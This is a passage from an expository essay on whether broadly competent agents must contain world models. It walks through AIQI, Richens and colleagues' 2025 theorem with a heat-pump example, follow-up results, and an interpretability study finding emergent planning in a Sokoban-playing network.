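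An agent that predicts only its returns may be slow to adapt when its goal changes. Suppose the owner decides that 16 degrees is now the right temperature and tells the agent. An agent that can predict temperatures could work out at once which commands will bring the new reward. AIQI has learned which commands brought the old reward, and unless some of its return-predictors already allow for such announcements, it will keep giving those commands until it has learned from new returns, much as a well-practised rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

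AIQI may also contain a hidden model of the world. The correct return-predictor gives the probabilities that the true environment and AIQI's own policy jointly produce, and one way to calculate them is to simulate both. In the idealised version, the set of return-predictors is broad enough to include such simulations. But AIQI won't necessarily come to rely on one, because a return-predictor can ignore whatever doesn't affect the reward. For example, if snow drifts past the window in a complicated pattern, AIXI reweights its hypotheses by how well they predict the snow, but AIQI does not. The version that Kim and Lee ran used patterns in at most 96 bits of recent history, which is very far from simulating the world.

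A better candidate for general competence without hypotheses is Optimal Direct Policy Search, which Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2011. As Kim and Lee describe it, the method goes through a list of computable policies and evaluates each by trying it repeatedly. It resembles Mårtensson's search through controllers, except that it looks for high reward instead of stability. But it assumes that the agent's life divides into episodes of limited length, so that a policy which ends badly doesn't affect the trials of the next. AIQI's theorem doesn't require the agent to start afresh, but this is partly because the theorem doesn't count what the agent has already lost, as the example of the broken heating shows.

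## Whether broad competence implies a model of the world

Optimal Direct Policy Search can work without hypotheses because it tries each policy many times, but an agent with a new task often has to do it well the first time. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from interacting with it without learning to represent it. Richens, Abel and colleagues give the strongest reply so far in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They prove that if an agent does well at enough different goals, an observer can work out how its world behaves just by asking it to choose between goals.

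### Reading the world off an agent's choices

The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other.

Its goals consist of simple sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require a sequence of sub-goals, as when a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger. A composite goal contains several such sequences, and completing any one of them achieves the goal. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

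The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. This condition limits the agent's regret and applies regardless of how the agent works or how it learned.

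Suppose a heat pump has a sticky valve, so that when the room is at 18 degrees, the command "warm" takes it to 19 with a probability of 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the agent controlling the pump a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Both involve 20 attempts to warm the room from 18 degrees, with the room returning to 18 after each one. The agent signals its choice with a command before the attempts begin. If it sends "warm", at most k attempts must succeed, and if it sends "cool", more than k must succeed. The agent can't influence whether the valve sticks, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative.

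| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.77 | Cool |
| 13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Cool |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Warm |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Warm |

The observer raises k one step at a time. A perfect agent switches its first command when k reaches 14, so the observer estimates the probability as 14/20, or 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must also switch at 14, because the worse alternative is never close enough to the better one to be allowed. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 13, 14 or 15, which gives an estimate of 0.65, 0.7 or 0.75.

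Richens and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability and n is the greatest depth at which the agent meets the condition. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening command takes one, so 20 attempts have a depth of 41. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.14, which is looser than the true worst case of 0.05. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole table of probabilities. Richens and colleagues call any such table, if its errors are small enough, a world model.

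The bound shrinks slowly as goals get deeper. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for the sticky valve, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would have to handle goals with more than 2,600 attempts. For a rare outcome with a probability of 0.001, the bound for the same agent at a depth of 41 is about 0.008, eight times the probability, so a competent agent may have learned very little about unlikely disasters.

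Simpler goals can still reveal a lot. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) offers the agent only two sequences at a time. With the sticky valve, a perfect agent would rather try for three successes in a row (a probability of 0.34) than for one failure (0.30), but would rather try for one failure than for four successes in a row (0.24). From these two choices alone, the observer can conclude that the valve's probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.72.

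### Agents with short horizons or a single goal

The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose the goal is for the room to be at 19 degrees after the next command. If "warm" has a 0.7 probability of achieving this and "cool" has a 0.1 probability, the agent sends "warm". It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.02 and 0.01. The choice shows that "warm" is at least as likely to work as "cool", but does not limit the value of either probability.

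To prove this in general, Richens and colleagues consider a world where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for the next step, whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value for them. Longer goals reveal more because both alternatives can depend on the same action, so the agent has to compare how often "warm" works with how often it fails.

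The theorem also requires many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer could learn about the environment from a policy that is perfect for a single goal. If the environment has n states and m actions, and the observer starts by treating all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely, the observer could learn n log₂ m bits. This holds for any reward that depends on the state, as long as some states are better than others.

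For example, if a room has seven possible temperatures and the only commands are "warm" and "cool", the policy provides seven bits, one for the correct command at each temperature, but a full description of that world takes 84 separate probabilities. A thermostat can therefore do its one job perfectly while containing very little information about the room. Harwood and colleagues also find the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural. This criticism is fair, because the goals include requirements that few people have, such as a heat pump working at most 13 times out of 20.

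The homeostat, Nussbaum's controller and Exp3 each pursue a single aim and find what works by acting. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns an agent that must choose well the first time it is given a goal, before making any attempt. Exp3 would start by choosing between the two alternatives with equal probability. AIQI also pursues only one reward, but if it did well at many goals the first time it was given them, its predictions of reward would have to contain the same information about the valve.

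### New goals and new surroundings

In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that adapt to changes in their surroundings rather than in their goals. An agent that adapts well enough to a large enough range of these changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what influences what. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

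Suppose there is an unlit candle beside the thermostat. The room's temperature and the thermometer's reading rise and fall together, so an agent can predict both perfectly, and plan for any goal involving them, without knowing which one causes the other to change. Once the candle is lit, that knowledge matters. An agent that knows the room's temperature affects the reading can work out that a high reading no longer means a warm room, while an agent that thinks the reading affects the room's temperature may conclude that the candle has heated the room.

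This helps separate two abilities that the behavioural tests also distinguished. Devaluing a rat's food changes the rat's goal, while reversing the effects of a lever changes the rat's surroundings. An animal could respond well to the first kind of change and poorly to the second, and the two theorems together explain why that wouldn't be surprising.

### Is the model in the agent or in the questions?

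In this procedure, the agent only sends "warm" or "cool", while the observer designs the goals, finds the switch and divides 14 by 20. So one could argue that the observer builds the model and that the agent never had one.

The figure 0.7 can't come from the observer's procedure, though, because the procedure is the same for every world and its only input is the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts nearly optimally according to its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs. If such an agent believed the valve worked only 40 per cent of the time, it would switch at 8 and the observer would get 0.4, so the result depends on something in the agent.

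The agent gives its answers before anyone runs the heat pump, so it must have stored the information somewhere. The pump also determines the figure, since anyone can run it and count the successes, but nobody would say that it contains a model of itself. The theorem is stronger than the interpretations of thermostats as Bayesian reasoners because it lets the observer recover the true probabilities, within a stated error.

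Cifuentes shows that the agent needs little else. Because the goals have no time limit, it can send commands at random after its first choice and still do as well as possible. Sooner or later the room will be at 18 degrees when the agent happens to send "warm", and that counts as an attempt. The agent reasons only at the first step, where it calculates which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might not hold if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

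The same argument lets Cifuentes extend the theorem to agents that can't see the state they are in. The extension works only because the goals still refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent might need no knowledge of the world. For example, an agent whose thermometer is stuck at 20 can always meet the goal of making it read 20.

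An agent can also do well without information by choosing at random. In each of the observer's questions about k, the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so an agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Its failure rate on these goals is therefore no more than 0.5, although it knows nothing about the valve. The original theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes proves a version for agents that choose at random, but only for failure rates below 0.5.

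*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) criticizes the earlier theorems for giving the agent an explicit label for its task and recovering the model by changing that label. It removes the label, leaving the agent with only its own history, and examines what the agent's memory must then contain. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that low average regret requires a world model, even without perfect choices, and that when part of the world is hidden it also requires a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

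These results come closer than the 2025 theorem to showing that an agent has hypotheses. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are fixed and concerns only whether the agent has learned them, so a table that gives the valve a 0.7 chance of working has no alternatives to compete with and never needs revising. But when something relevant is hidden, the agent has to keep track of what it can infer about it from its history, as the heat-pump agent did with its doubtful wiring.

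### Tables and models that nobody consults

A lookup table would satisfy the theorem, because the proof treats the agent only as a rule that links goals and histories to actions. The obstacle is again size. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* points out that limited memory rules out a table for every possible situation. For the room with seven temperatures and two commands, Cifuentes's formula gives more than 10⁷⁵ goals of depth nine that offer just two sequences.

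However, a table that answered only the observer's questions would be tiny. Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires the agent to do well on only a small set of goals. A list of 20 answers that changes from "cool" to "warm" at k = 14 would pass the test for the sticky valve but be useless for anything else. It seems reasonable to call this list a clumsy way of writing down 0.7. It resembles the lettered note in Wentworth's theorem, which the regulator couldn't use in calculations.

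Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy must encode a world model. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. An earlier version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is safer than "need", as long as it means only that the information is there.

Much of the disagreement again comes from the word "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that people use "world model" for anything from a system that predicts the next state to one that generates video. If mutual information is enough for a model, the theorem shows that the agents it covers have one. It can't show that they have models in Kennaway's sense, because it doesn't address inner signals. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an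 informal companion to the paper by Harwood and colleagues, acknowledges the same limit in its own result. Information in an agent's actions must come from something inside it, but that alone doesn't show a structure worth calling a world model.

The experiment in the 2025 paper doesn't close this gap, because every agent in it chose its actions by planning with a learned model. Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in it. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from agents known to have one, but it gives no evidence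 about agents that learned without one.

### Plans inside a network with no planner

Researchers have to examine and alter an agent's internals to find out whether it uses a model. The best evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. One careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so thinking ahead helps.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a type of neural network that plays Sokoban well. It learns from rewards and has no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves. It updates a grid-shaped memory several times before each move, and it plays better when given extra time to compute. This behaviour suggests planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

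Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network on 250 million moves. The board was an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets, and the network had three layers, each of which updated its memory three times per move. The researchers decided in advance that the network would count as planning if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let the results influence what it did.

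For each square, they first looked for the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. To read these from the network's memory, they used linear probes, which are formulas that take a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. They fitted the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

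The probes predicted the player's later moves and pushes far better than similar probes that were given only the board. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could compute a solution itself, and then the plan would be in the probe instead of the network. The observer's questions raised the same worry. The smallest probes had only 160 adjustable numbers and read the memory for one square at a time, so they had little capacity to solve puzzles themselves.

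Bush and colleagues then watched the decoded plans change as the network computed. In one example, it began with a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one, apparently because the short route wouldn't work. In others, it extended a plan forward from a box or backward from a target, often working on several parts at once. They compare this to a search that runs from both ends in parallel, which differs from the methods programmers usually build into planners. The plans often had flaws, such as a missing step, but they usually formed connected paths.

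Finally, by changing the activity that represented one plan, they could get the network to form a different plan and carry it out. This shows that the network uses what the probes found, which the theorem could not establish.

Richens and colleagues warn that such evidence can be circular, because researchers who assume that an agent will respond sensibly to changes in its inner model have already assumed that it has a causal model. The warning seems less serious here, since altering the plan could have turned out to have no effect on the network's moves.

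The study also covers only one network design and one game. The network's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which probably makes plans easier to form and to find. The account of how plans develop is mostly qualitative. A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, so the network may also use other information.

### Planning from small adjustments

The Sokoban network is good evidence for the gradualist view. It had no plans in its first game but did in later ones, and training changed only the strengths of its connections, in small steps, using feedback from rewards. If connection strengths count as quantities, the planning network differs from the untrained one only in degree.

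But the trained network, unlike the untrained one, forms and abandons routes without moving a box. Bush and colleagues found that these plans appeared during training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra computing time. That ability is hard to explain as ordinary feedback, because the board stays the same while the network computes. A thermostat given more time with the same reading has nothing further to correct. This looks like what Adler calls a superficial difference in kind, in which gradual underlying changes produce a new operation.

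The network's design before training also matters. The designers gave it a memory and let it update that memory several times before acting, so it could already compute without moving. An engineer had to make the same additions to the Smith predictor before it could try out a command. Through training, the network learned to use these features, but training did not have to create them. A thermostat has only one fixed rule, and no adjustment of its gain would produce a plan.

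Sokoban also does not show that the network forms hypotheses about the world. The whole board is visible and every push has a predictable result, so there is only one possible state of the world to consider. The network compares courses of action. Researchers could test whether rival hypotheses arise in the same way by hiding part of the board and looking for two incompatible layouts in the network's memory.
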